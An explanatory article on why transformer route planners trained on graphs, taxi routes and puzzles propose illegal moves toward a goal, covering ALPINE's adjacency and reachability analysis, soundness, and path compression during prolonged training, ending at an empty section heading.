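# Illegal shortcuts in sequence models: why learned planners propose moves that break the rules, and how training changes this

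## Legal moves, goals and sequence models

A sequence model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next item in a sequence, given the items so far. Language models are the best-known kind. Researchers also train sequence models on taxi routes, board games and paths through networks, where a correct sequence is a plan that leads from a starting point to a goal. These plans have to follow rules. For example, a taxi can turn only where there is a street, and a bishop can move only diagonally. The trained models follow the rules most of the time, and an illegal shortcut is one way they break them.

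Much of the research goes back to a route planner that Vafa, Chen and colleagues built from records of New York taxi rides in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They wrote each ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained models to predict the next direction. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets joining them. A turn is legal if a street leaves the current intersection in that direction, and stopping is legal only at the destination. If the destination lies to the northeast and the model outputs "NE" at an intersection whose only streets run north and west, it has proposed an illegal shortcut, a step that would bring the plan nearer its goal but is not legal from the current state. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), Zhong, Liao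 and colleagues use the phrase slightly more broadly, for an invalid move toward any chosen future token, not just the last one, the goal.

### How the model produces a plan

The items in a sequence are called tokens. In ordinary text they are words or pieces of words, and in the taxi data they are directions and the names of intersections. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

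Next-token prediction trains the model to give a high probability to the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), derives this from the more general cross-entropy loss. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. The formula has no term for rules, so at any one position, probability given to a legal alternative raises the loss exactly as much as the same probability given to an impossible move. The model can learn that a move is illegal only from its absence in the data, and many legal moves are also rare there.

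During training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even when it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. When the model later generates a plan, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this mismatch can cause one wrong prediction to lead to a series of further errors. The mismatch is especially severe for illegal moves, because a training set of legal routes contains no examples of what comes after an illegal step.

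Generation also requires a rule for choosing a token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be drawn. If a model gives 0.90 to a good move, 0.06 to a legal but useless one and 0.04 to an illegal one, greedy decoding never produces the illegal move in that position, while sampling from those probabilities produces it about once in 25 draws. A report that a model "makes illegal moves" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the decoding method.

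The model summarises the sequence so far in a hidden state, a vector of numbers computed between input and output. Any information the model uses about its current position and goal has to pass through such vectors. How hard the summary is to compute depends on the format of the data. The last token gives the current position if each token names a place, but if each token names a move, as in the taxi data, the model has to work out the position from the origin and every turn since.

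### A plan as a path in a graph

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical study of planning in language models, treats planning as finding a path in a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with one-way connections (edges) between them. For example, a mathematical proof is a path from axioms to a theorem, and the solution to a stacking puzzle is a path from one arrangement of blocks to another. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid path in such a graph as a sequence of nodes that starts at the source, ends at the target and has an edge from each node to the next.

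A small graph will serve for examples. It has eight nodes: Start, A, B, C, D, E, F and Goal. Its eight edges are

- Start → A and Start → B
- A → C and A → E
- B → D and B → F
- C → Goal and D → Goal

No edge leaves E, F or Goal. There are two valid paths from Start to Goal, one through A and C and the other through B and D. In the format of Wang and colleagues, a training sequence lists the source and the target, followed by the path, so the first path becomes "Start Goal Start A C Goal". At test time the model is given only the first two tokens and has to generate the rest. It is never given a list of edges, so it has to learn them from the training paths. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the same test and describes it as a measure of two sorts of information.

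The adjacency Adj(*i*, *k*) is 1 if there is an edge from node *i* to node *k*, and 0 otherwise. The reachability Reach(*t*, *k*) is 1 if some sequence of edges leads from node *k* to the target node *t*, and 0 otherwise. A node counts as reaching itself. In the example, Adj(A, Goal) = 0 because no edge joins them, but Reach(Goal, A) = 1 because A leads to Goal through C.

Wang and colleagues give a simple procedure for planning with both tables. At node *i* with target *t*, it lists every node *k* for which Adj(*i*, *k*) = 1 and Reach(*t*, *k*) = 1, moves to one of them at random, and repeats until it reaches *t*. If the tables are correct and the target is reachable from the source, the output is a valid path. The procedure needs the reachability test because following real edges alone would sometimes lead it into E. If it skipped the adjacency test, it could jump to any node from which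 Goal can be reached, even without an edge to that node.

### Four outcomes of a single step

Put the planner at A, with Goal as the target. The table gives the possible next nodes, leaving out Start and A itself.

| Next node | Edge from A? | Leads to Goal? | Edges left to Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | yes | yes | 1 | legal and useful |
| E | yes | no | none possible | legal, but a dead end |
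| D | no | yes | 1 | illegal, toward the goal |
| Goal | no | yes | 0 | illegal, toward the goal |
| B | no | yes | 2 | illegal, no help |
| F | no | no | none possible | illegal, no help |

An illegal shortcut has to leave fewer edges to Goal than before, as the jumps from A to D and from A to Goal do. The jump from A to B is also illegal, but it isn't a shortcut because A and B are both two edges from Goal. A test that checked only whether Goal is reachable from B would wrongly count it as one.

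The jump from A to Goal skips a node on a real path. Dai and colleagues give a similar example with names, in which the true chain runs from David to John to Kim but the model goes straight from David to Kim. The jump from A to D crosses to the other route. The graph has edges from A to C and from B to D, but none from A to D or from B to C, so whether a move is legal depends on both the current node and the next one. To rule out D at A, the model has to use both nodes together, because D can be a likely node on the way to Goal and still be an illegal move from A.

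An illegal shortcut is also a simpler mistake than a dead end in one respect, because it is easier to detect. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* that checking a transition in a graph means looking up one pair of nodes. Knowing that E is a dead end requires knowing what lies beyond it, which can take a long search in a large graph.

Suppose a planner has gone from Start to B and now proposes C, although no edge connects B to C. It may have given more weight to C being one edge from Goal than to the missing edge. Or its internal estimate of its position may be wrong, so that it has computed a move for A, where C is legal and the best choice. Both explanations predict the same output token. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that, in general, behaviour underdetermines the mechanism behind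 it, and they examine the internals of a taxi model for that reason.

Changing the target to F gives a rough first test. C doesn't help reach F, so an error due to the goal should become less common, whereas a model that mistakes its position for A should keep proposing the moves available at A. The test is clean only if changing the target doesn't affect the model's position estimate, which can't be assumed. The data format also matters. In the node-by-node format, the last token gives the current position, B, so it is hard to see how a competent model would get it wrong. With taxi turns or chess moves, a model could plausibly get its position wrong at any step.

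### Soundness

The strictest standard for legality is soundness. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, define it as follows. Let *s* be a sequence of moves, and let *W*(*s*) be the set of moves that the rules allow after *s*. A sequence is legal if each of its moves lies in the allowed set for the moves before it. Let *m*(*s*) be the move that the model, with a given decoding rule, chooses after *s*. The model is sound if

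*m*(*s*) ∈ *W*(*s*) for every legal sequence *s* with *W*(*s*) ≠ ∅.

In the example graph, *W*(Start, A) = {C, E}. After Start, A, E, the set is empty, so the definition does not constrain the model there.

The word "every" makes this definition demanding, because it includes sequences that no sensible planner would produce and that the training data never contained. One counterexample refutes soundness, and successful trials can establish it only if they cover all the cases. The definition also applies to the model together with its decoding rule, so a model can be sound under greedy decoding and unsound under sampling.

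A sound planner need not reach its goal or vary its routes. A planner that always goes from Start to A to E is sound even though it never reaches the goal, and one that always takes the route through A and C is sound even if it never uses B. Vafa and colleagues use a stronger notion, under which a model recovers the rules of its environment only if it can generate all the legal sequences and no others. Since a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, they have to choose a threshold below which a probability counts as zero. Balogh and Jelasity's definition depends only on the chosen move, so it needs no threshold.

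Learning theory gives a reason to settle for soundness, because a method can learn to produce only legal output without complete knowledge of the rules. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reviews two results about learning a language from examples, where a "language" is any set of valid strings. Gold proved in 1967 that for some quite simple families of languages, no method can be sure of eventually identifying the right one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for every countable family, some method eventually generates only valid new strings. However, the second result describes what some method can do in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular transformer (the network design behind current language models) will do the same after a finite amount of training.

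### What a high next-token score leaves open

Researchers usually test a trained model by running it on held-out sequences and counting how often its top prediction is legal. A model can get a nearly perfect score on this test and still be far from sound.

One problem with scoring a model by how often its moves are legal is that random guesses can also be legal. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4, the game in which players drop disks into seven columns. In their version, play continues until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is already full. A "model" that always gives each column a probability of one seventh uses no information about the board, yet on a board with 1,000 rows it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states. Guessing works less well on street maps. The Manhattan graph has on average a little over two streets leaving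 each intersection, so a uniform guess among eight compass directions would be legal roughly 27% of the time. A score of 99% would therefore be a real achievement on the Manhattan map but not on the 1,000-row board, and it can't be interpreted without knowing the guessing rate for the environment.

The score is also an average over the positions in the test data. Soundness covers all other positions too, and those are where models tend to fail. Balogh and Jelasity's best chess models made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on their test games, but none of the 24 models in the study was sound.

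A single illegal move makes a whole route unusable. A taxi cannot drive a route with 40 legal turns and one impossible one, even though about 98% of the turns are legal. In the example graph, the path Start, A, D, Goal fails because one of its three steps does not follow a real edge. Vafa and colleagues' trained models scored 100% on next-token legality after rounding, yet between 1% and 4% of the complete routes they generated were invalid.

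### A different sense of "shortcut"

The word "shortcut" already has a meaning in machine learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. Their stock example is an image classifier that recognises cows in pastures but not at the beach, because grass was a good enough cue in the training pictures. Shortcuts in this sense are ways of arriving at an answer, whereas an illegal shortcut is a step in the answer itself, so it can be checked against the rules without knowing how the model produced it.

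Shortcut learning and illegal moves can occur separately. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) study a puzzle in which the prompt lists the edges of a graph with several arms, only one of which ends at the goal. Under teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct path so far, it can predict most of the path by looking up which edge leaves the latest node. They call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually responding to its trainer's cues. This is shortcut learning in the full sense because the model never learns to pick the right arm. But the lookup follows real edges, so a model that relies on it can follow the wrong arm without making an illegal move. Conversely, a taxi model that has lost track of its location may propose an impossible turn even though it encodes the streets correctly and relies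 on no misleading cue.

Sometimes the two coincide. Suppose a model trained on the example graph learns to favour nodes that often come just before Goal in the training paths. This cue is easy to learn and usually points to a sensible node. At A, however, the model favours C and D equally, and moving from A to D is an illegal shortcut.

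## How a transformer weighs the map against the goal

Wang and colleagues' planning procedure looks up each candidate node in an adjacency table and a reachability table. In *ALPINE*, they also work out where a small transformer can store these tables and how it combines them. Roughly, the model adds one number for the edge to another for the target. A high number for the target can partly make up for a missing edge, so illegal shortcuts get some of the probability.

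### Where the two tables sit

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current position, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Residual connections add each part's input to its output, so information about the current token also passes through. In a sequence such as "Start Goal Start A C Goal", the target is always the second token and the current node is the latest one.

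Wang and colleagues construct by hand a transformer with one layer and one attention head. All its attention goes to the second token, which is the target. The value matrix, which attention applies to this token, holds the reachability table, so attention outputs the target's row of that table, with a 1 for every node that can reach the target. The feed-forward network holds the adjacency table. It subtracts the reachability values, which leaves only the current node, and then outputs that node's row, with a 1 for every node to which an edge leads. The layer adds the two rows. If a large constant *c* multiplies both tables, a node with an edge from the current node and a route to the target scores 2*c*, and every other node scores at most *c* + 1.

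They prove that for any graph and any *ε* > 0, some transformer of this kind generates a valid path for every reachable pair of source and target with probability at least 1 − *ε*. Each token's vector (its embedding) needs only two more entries than the graph has nodes. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The proof fills in both tables from the true graph, which a trained model is never given.

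### Why a sum lets illegal shortcuts in

For the current node *i*, the target *t* and a candidate *k*, the score is

score(*k*) = *M*(*i*, *k*) + *V*(*t*, *k*)

where *M* is the model's version of the adjacency table and *V* its version of the reachability table. Suppose both are correct and contain only zeros and ones, and put the planner at A in the example graph, with Goal as the target. C scores 2. The dead end E scores 1, because it has an edge from A. D and Goal also score 1, because they lead to the target, although A has no edge to either. So a legal dead end and an illegal shortcut get the same score. The sum shows how many of the two properties a node has but not which.

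Greedy decoding would still choose C. Under sampling, the risk depends on how far apart the scores are and how many candidates of each kind there are. In an invented example, a graph has 100 nodes. From the current node, 3 are legal and useful, 12 are legal and useless, 40 are illegal but able to reach the target, and 45 are illegal and unable to reach it. Assume all 40 are nearer the target than the current node is, so they count as illegal shortcuts. The table shows each group's share of the probability when the scores are multiplied by 5 or by 10 before the softmax.

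| Candidates | Number | Score | Share at ×5 | Share at ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and useful | 3 | 2 | 89.5% | 99.92% |
| Legal, useless | 12 | 1 | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| Illegal shortcuts | 40 | 1 | 8.0% | 0.06% |
| Neither | 45 | 0 | 0.06% | almost 0 |

At a multiplier of 5, each illegal shortcut is 148 times less likely than each useful legal move, but there are 40 shortcuts and only 3 useful legal moves, so the shortcuts together have about 8% of the probability. At a multiplier of 10, each shortcut is about 22,000 times less likely, and their combined share falls to about 0.06%. The ranking of the nodes is the same in both cases, so a greedy decoder would make the same choice.

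The formula suggests that the rarity of illegal shortcuts depends more on how sharply the adjacency entries separate edges from non-edges than on the strength of the pull toward the goal. A useful legal node and an illegal shortcut both get the reachability entry, so their scores differ only by the adjacency entry. In this example, multiplying the adjacency entries by 10 while keeping the reachability multiplier at 5 still reduces the shortcuts' share to about 0.06%. Raising only the reachability multiplier to 10 leaves the share at about 8%. The goal can outweigh the rule only when no legal move has a high reachability entry, which can easily happen when the training data is incomplete.

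### What training puts in the tables

To study learning, Wang and colleagues simplify the transformer until the formula above holds exactly. They fix the attention on the target, reduce the feed-forward network to a single matrix and drop the normalisation steps. They then calculate how the next-token loss changes with each entry. For the adjacency entry *M*(*i*, *k*), the derivative is

−(number of steps from *i* to *k* in the data) + (number of steps from *i* to *k* that the model expects)

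where the second term adds up the probability that the model gives to *k* at every position in the data where *i* is the current node. Training moves the entry in the direction opposite to the derivative, and there are three cases:

- If the training paths visit *i* and leave it for other nodes but never go from there to *k*, the first term is zero and the second is positive, so the entry keeps falling.
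- If the step from *i* to *k* does occur, the entry can't fall forever, because the second term shrinks as it falls and the first then pushes it back up.
- If no path ever leaves *i*, the derivative is zero and the entry stays at its starting value.

The same holds for the reachability entry *V*(*t*, *k*), with the target in place of the current node.

So the model can learn from legal paths alone that a move is illegal, as long as the current node often appears in those paths followed by other nodes. But training pushes against a non-edge only in proportion to the probability the model still gives it. The push weakens as that probability shrinks, so some probability remains after any finite amount of training.

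The weights of trained models fit this account fairly well. In one-layer, one-head transformers without the simplifications, Wang and colleagues found that almost all the attention went to the target, especially in the more accurate models. They also extracted the part of the output that depends on the current node. In a 100-node graph with embeddings of 120 numbers, the large entries in this part matched the real edges exactly. The average gap between the entries for edges and those for non-edges kept growing until training converged.

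On graphs of up to 500 nodes with the same embedding size, both the match and accuracy got worse. Embeddings shorter than the number of nodes can't exactly represent a table with one row per node, so the model has to approximate it. Adding attention heads made little difference, and adding layers helped slightly at most.

Feng and colleagues measured how often one-layer models trained on 300-node graphs take illegal steps. They sampled paths from the models, and resampled whenever a path didn't end at the target. Of the paths they kept, 5.4% contained an illegal step when the embedding size was 120, and 2.4% when it was 384. The measured gap between edges and non-edges was 0.110 in the smaller models and 0.202 in the larger ones. We would expect this if a blurred adjacency table causes illegal steps, but the larger models also had about nine times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't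 isolate the cause.

### Missing entries and missing chains

The derivative depends only on steps that occur in the data. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the true adjacency and reachability tables from the observed ones. An edge is in the observed adjacency table if some training path uses it. A node *k* is in the observed reachability table for target *t* if some training path to *t* passes through *k* after its source. The source doesn't count because training raises reachability entries only for next nodes, and the source is never the next node on the path.

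The observed reachability table can lack facts that follow easily from the data. Suppose a training set for the example graph contains every edge as a one-step path, plus the paths A → C → Goal and B → D → Goal, but no path from Start to Goal. A person would join the edge from Start to A with the path from A to Goal. But the observed table for Goal contains only C, D and Goal. A and B are missing because they appear only as sources in paths to Goal.

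Suppose we ask the model for a path from Start to Goal. A and B each score 1 for their edges from Start. C, D and Goal each score 1 because they are recorded as able to reach the target. No node scores 2, so two legal moves, both correct, tie with three illegal shortcuts, and the shortcuts together get about 60% of the probability. Multiplying all the scores by a larger number leaves them tied. The outcome depends on whether the adjacency entries are larger than the reachability entries. Feng and colleagues prove a general version for a transformer that they construct: if no neighbour of the current node is recorded as reaching the target, the model almost certainly outputs either a neighbour or a node that is recorded as reaching it, and nothing in the construction makes it prefer the neighbour.

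Wang and colleagues checked the claim about chaining in a small experiment with the simplified model. They trained it on three datasets from one 10-node graph: all the one-step paths, those plus 20% of the longer paths, and all possible paths. The adjacency weights captured the true edges each time, but the reachability weights captured only the reachability relations present in each dataset.

For full transformers, the test pairs were sorted by how much chaining each one requires. A pair has degree 0 if the source is already recorded as reaching the target, and degree 1 if only a neighbour of the source is. At degree 2, a path must take one step to reach a node with such a neighbour, and degree 3 covers everything harder. Accuracy was much lower at degrees 2 and 3 in most configurations, even with six layers and six heads.

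*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* repeats the test with one-layer models on many random 100-node graphs. The training data contained every edge but only 10% of the reachable pairs. Ordinary next-token training produced valid paths for about 93% of degree-0 pairs, 87% of degree-1, 64% of degree-2 and 31% of degree-3. The theory predicts this decline, but the figures count every kind of failure. An incomplete reachability table can also lead the model through legal moves to a dead end, so the drop doesn't measure the rate of illegal shortcuts.

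There is also evidence that models do some chaining. Wang and colleagues found that reachable pairs missing from the training paths got about the same weights as unreachable pairs. Feng and colleagues repeated the measurement with a similar probe on three model architectures and five graph sizes. Observed pairs always had the highest weights, but in 13 of the 15 combinations, the weights of unobserved reachable pairs were closer to those of observed pairs than to those of unreachable pairs. The weights apparently carry some information about routes that no single training path showed.

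Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) present a stronger challenge in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained deeper transformers on the edges of one large graph, with many separate arms leading out from a root, and on complete paths for some of the arms. The models then found paths along the remaining arms, whose edges they had seen only one at a time. A model that only stored edges in a lookup table would need one chained lookup for each step of the path, which should be extremely hard to learn without guidance at each step. Noroozizadeh and colleagues find that the models instead learn embeddings whose similarity reflects how many steps apart the nodes are.

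The training conditions were more favourable than in *ALPINE*. On large graphs, for example, the models needed to see every edge in both directions. Still, the result means that next-token training doesn't always produce a failure to chain. Geometric memory may also make illegal moves more likely. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe retrieval from a lookup table as precise and retrieval from a geometric memory as approximate, and they mention invented associations as a possible side effect. If nearby nodes have similar embeddings, the model could easily treat a node two steps away as a neighbour. The similarity would help the model find the goal but make legal moves harder to distinguish from illegal ones.

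### What the training loss leaves undecided

*ALPINE* shows the direction in which training pushes each entry, but not where it ends up. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, describe the endpoint of supervised fine-tuning, which here means next-token training on correct paths. They drop the sum and assume only that the scores are some function of the target and the current node. Let *N*(*t*, *i*, *k*) be the number of times that *k* comes next in the data when the target is *t* and the current node is *i*. At the optimum, the probability of *k* is

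*N*(*t*, *i*, *k*) / Σ *N*(*t*, *i*, *k*′)

where the sum runs over all next nodes *k*′. If the data never contain *t* and *i* together, the sum is zero and any probability distribution is optimal.

Under the assumption, all positions with the same target and current node must get the same prediction, so the loss splits into one term for each pair of target and current node. Each term is smallest when the prediction equals the observed frequencies. A pair that never occurs contributes no term.

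Suppose nine training paths to Goal go from Start to A and one goes from Start to B. The model with the lowest training loss then gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, even though both routes are equally good. It gives every illegal move zero probability because the training paths contain none. Now suppose no training path to D visits Start. When the target is D and the current node is Start, a model that correctly moves to B has the same training loss as one that takes an illegal shortcut straight to D.

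For pairs that occur in the data, a model with enough capacity and training would make no illegal moves. For all other pairs, legality depends on how the model generalises, and the additive score is one way to generalise. With 100 nodes, an arbitrary function of target, current node and next node has a million values, while the two tables in the sum have 20,000 entries in total. An edge that the model learned on the way to one target therefore counts for every other target too. This sharing lets the model plan for new pairs, but the model must also apply each reachability entry at every current node, including those from which the step is illegal.

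The theorem also explains why more training on the same paths may not necessarily repair the reachability table. Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that if a model inferred a new route and moved some probability to it, at a pair that appears in the data, its predictions would depart from the observed frequencies. Its loss would rise even if the route were valid.

Even an edge that is in the data may leave only a faint trace. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. With four blocks there are 73 arrangements, and each is a node. The training set had 50,000 paths and used every legal move at least once, but after training the weights for some of the rare moves were weak. (The same paper proves that reward-based training with a penalty for illegal steps can recover both tables,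 though illegal shortcuts and legal dead ends still tie.)

The adjacency entry is the only thing that separates a useful legal move from an illegal shortcut. A weak entry for a real edge doesn't raise the score of any illegal move, but it lowers the score of the legal one. If the only good move from some arrangement is rare, its lead over the shortcuts shrinks, and the model may choose an illegal move instead.

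The earlier Blocksworld experiment in *ALPINE* had more reassuring results, but it never required chaining because no test pair had a degree of 2 or more. With 80% of the pairs used for training and 20% for testing, accuracy came close to 100%, and the adjacency weights matched the true table almost perfectly. An arrangement with all four blocks in one stack, for example, has only one legal move. A path without repeats can't pass through it, so the missing entries for it in the reachability table do no harm. A model can therefore do very well on this puzzle with the same gaps that cause trouble on the random graphs.

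### How far the account reaches

Much of this account assumes that only the target and the current node matter. A model needs nothing else to choose a legal and useful next step in a fixed graph. Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that attention went mostly to these two tokens in both one-layer and two-layer models. During supervised training, though, attention to the target peaked early and then slowly declined, while remaining dominant. They suspect that the model was overfitting and had begun to use other cues in the sequence. The theory would not cover an illegal step that depended on such cues.

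The sum is also an approximation, because the feed-forward network in a real transformer receives the target and the current node together and can combine them nonlinearly. Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the network's output for the two together with the sum of its outputs for each alone. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was between 0.87 and 0.93 depending on the size of the graph. That is close enough for the sum to be a useful description of these models. The sum is a less reliable guide to rare errors, because a small departure from it can change the probability of an illegal move by a large factor.

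A model that ignores how it reached the current node can't detect that it has just broken a rule. After an illegal jump from A to D, it would continue to Goal as if it had come from B. Feng and colleagues prove that adding a separate term for the previous node doesn't fix this, because no sum of this kind can detect illegal steps in general.

Finally, one layer is enough here only because the graph never changes and the model can store it in its weights. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study the case where the prompt lists the edges of a new graph. Each edge takes up separate tokens for its source and its end, so the model has to find an edge by its source but output its end. They prove that a one-layer transformer needs a capacity that grows with the number of edges to do even this, roughly with the square of the number of nodes in a dense graph. (They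 measure capacity as the number of heads times the embedding size times the numerical precision.)

With two layers, the first can copy each source to the token beside it and the second can look up the match. The required capacity then grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes, and it is enough for a full search with backtracking. With *k* layers, for *k* of 3 or more, Ma and Sojoudi construct a model that looks 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead, or 2 steps for three layers and 9 for six. Extra depth can therefore help planning a great deal. It helped little in *ALPINE* because one layer could already represent both tables, and nothing in the training data led the models to fill them in.

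In *ALPINE* the last token is always the current node, so the illegal shortcuts there come from the scores rather than from an error about the current position. A taxi model that receives its route only as a list of turns can't rely on the target and the latest token alone, because they don't determine its current position.

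## How frequent routes turn into false edges

In *ALPINE*, the gap in the weights between real edges and non-edges kept widening until training converged. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, found that transformers could learn a graph almost perfectly and then, after many more passes over the same paths, begin to use edges that don't exist. They call this path compression, because each false edge replaces a route of several steps. They also describe path reuse, an error from early in training in which the model follows a memorised edge that is missing from the graph in the prompt.

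### Memorised edges that the prompt lacks

Path reuse can happen only when the prompt supplies its own map. The researchers draw a subgraph from a fixed "underlying graph" and list its edges in the prompt, followed by a start and an end. Only the listed edges are legal. In *Graph for LLM (3)* (2026), a blog post, the paper's first author gives an example prompt with edges from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, where the route from 1 to 3 is 1, 2, 3. In the Start-to-Goal example, if a prompt listed every edge except the one from A to C, the answer Start, A, C, Goal would be illegal, even though every step in it was legal in other prompts.

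Dai and colleagues use two scores to test whether a model follows the graph in the prompt or the one it memorised. Exist accuracy is the share of answers whose edges are all in the underlying graph. Local accuracy also requires the answer to obey the prompt, and the difference between the two scores is the rate of path reuse. In an experiment on a 10-node graph with 225,808 subgraphs, exist accuracy rose while local accuracy was still low. The gap was wider when the model had less training data.

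*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this order in five-layer models. Each prompt contained a 10-node graph with 40% or 60% of its edges removed. The models soon reached 100% accuracy at finding routes through the full graph from memory, but their accuracy on the reduced graphs in the prompts rose more slowly. This is probably because a memorised edge is correct for every prompt that includes it, so memorising it lowers the loss from the start, while reading edges from the prompt requires a lookup that takes longer to learn.

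It is less clear that path reuse is an early phase in larger language models. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reversed the labels in eight text-classification datasets, so that to answer correctly a model had to follow the examples in the prompt over what it had memorised. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between the two. On film reviews, small models kept relying on memory, while large ones often followed the prompt. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that larger models tend to rely more on memory when recalling facts, with big differences between model families. These models clearly show a conflict between memory and prompt, but its timing and its relation to model size remain unsettled.

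### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

For path compression, the prompt names only the start and the end, without a map, so the model has to recall the route. Dai and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes divided into communities. They joined two nodes with probability *p*_in if both were in the same community and with a lower probability, *p*_out, otherwise. They trained the models on 90% of the available paths and tested them on the rest. They counted a path as correct only if all its edges existed, so by this definition lost accuracy means illegal moves and doesn't include legal dead ends.

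In the text of the paper, accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.98 with 10 communities and from 0.97 to 0.85 with 50. The appendix gives averages over three runs:

| Communities | *p*_in | *p*_out | Epoch 1 | Epoch 7 | Epoch 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 90.4% | 97.9% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 89.8% |
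| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 95.2% | 95.9% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 96.2% | 97.0% | 83.1% |

The text gives the drop to 0.98 for *p*_in = 0.6, but the averages show a drop of that size only for 0.3. With 50 communities, the lowest average is 88.8%, and its standard deviation between runs was 14 percentage points. Still, accuracy is highest at the middle checkpoint in all six rows, so the rise and fall looks reliable.

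Dai and colleagues conclude that graphs with few, clear communities resist compression, but those graphs also have more edges. With 10 communities and *p*_in = 0.6, a node has about 68 neighbours on average, against about 11 in the graph with 100 communities and *p*_out = 0.01. More neighbours mean shorter routes with fewer nodes to skip, and a jump that does skip nodes is more likely to follow a real edge. Density can't fully explain the result, though. The graphs in the fourth and last rows both have about 21 neighbours per node, but accuracy drops by 8 points in the fourth and by 14 in the last, where communities hardly matter.

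### Where the false edges lead

To see what kind of mistake the models make, Dai and colleagues sorted the wrong nodes by how many hops away they were. They did this for a graph that they describe as having "1000 communities". That can't be right for a graph of 1,000 nodes, because each community would contain a single node and *p*_in would apply to nothing. The appendix lists the same probabilities with 100 communities, so the graph almost certainly had 1,000 nodes in 100 communities. (In the blog post, the first author calls the paper "a bit rushed".)

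Jumps to a node three hops away were the most common error, and their share grew during training. The growth is better evidence that frequent routes turn into false edges than the high share is, because the graph stays the same while the errors change. The high share could have other causes. In a random graph with about 11 neighbours per node, roughly 60% of non-neighbours are exactly three hops away, so a model that picked wrong nodes at random would also make mostly three-hop errors. The typical shortest route is also three steps long, so a jump straight from the start to the target usually counts as a three-hop error.

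Dai and colleagues also report that the models skip nodes with few outgoing edges, especially "bridge" nodes between communities, and land on well-connected ones. In one graph, as accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.80, the average number of outgoing edges (out-degree) of the wrongly chosen nodes rose from 0.06 standard deviations below the mean to 0.025 above it. With about 21 edges per node, that is a shift of less than half an edge. The average out-degree of the nodes the models jumped from fell from 0.35 standard deviations above the mean to 0.25 above it. These figures cover the two ends of the false edge, so they provide little information about the nodes in between. The models may well be biased toward well-connected nodes, but the bias in these figures is slight.

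### How much of the route is left

A second measure is the uncompressed ratio, the length of the predicted path divided by the length of the true one. If the true path is Start, A, C, Goal and the model answers Start, A, Goal, the answer has two steps instead of three, and the ratio is 0.67. A falling ratio suggests the model is leaving nodes out. But the ratio doesn't measure legality. The answer Start, A, D, Goal has a ratio of 1, although the step from A to D is illegal.

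Adding layers didn't stop the ratio from falling, and shallower models held up somewhat better. Dai and colleagues also compared three transformer designs, LLaMA-2, Qwen-2 and Mixtral, each trained from scratch. The ratio peaked in the first epoch for Mixtral and in the second for the other two, then declined in all three. They infer that the cause lies in the training data. The comparison makes a quirk of one design an unlikely cause, but all three are decoder-only transformers trained with the same objective, so it can't rule out the objective.

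Dai and colleagues then turned the routes into prose. In a graph of 500 nodes and 25 communities, each node became a person and each edge became one of 40 relations, such as friend or supervisor. Gemini-2.5-lite, a Google language model, wrote an 80-word story for each route. The researchers trained models with 6 to 24 layers on the stories, prompted them with a person's name and checked whether the people in the continuation appeared in an order that the graph allows.

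The ratio peaked early in training, when the training and validation losses were already low, and then settled at a lower level. A four-layer model trained on DocRED, a collection of documents with a hand-made graph of their facts, showed a similar decline. Low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps the chain of relations intact. The link to illegal shortcuts is looser here than in the graph experiments, because the prompt sets no goal, and a story can leave out a person without inventing a relation between the other two.

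### A mixture of short and long steps

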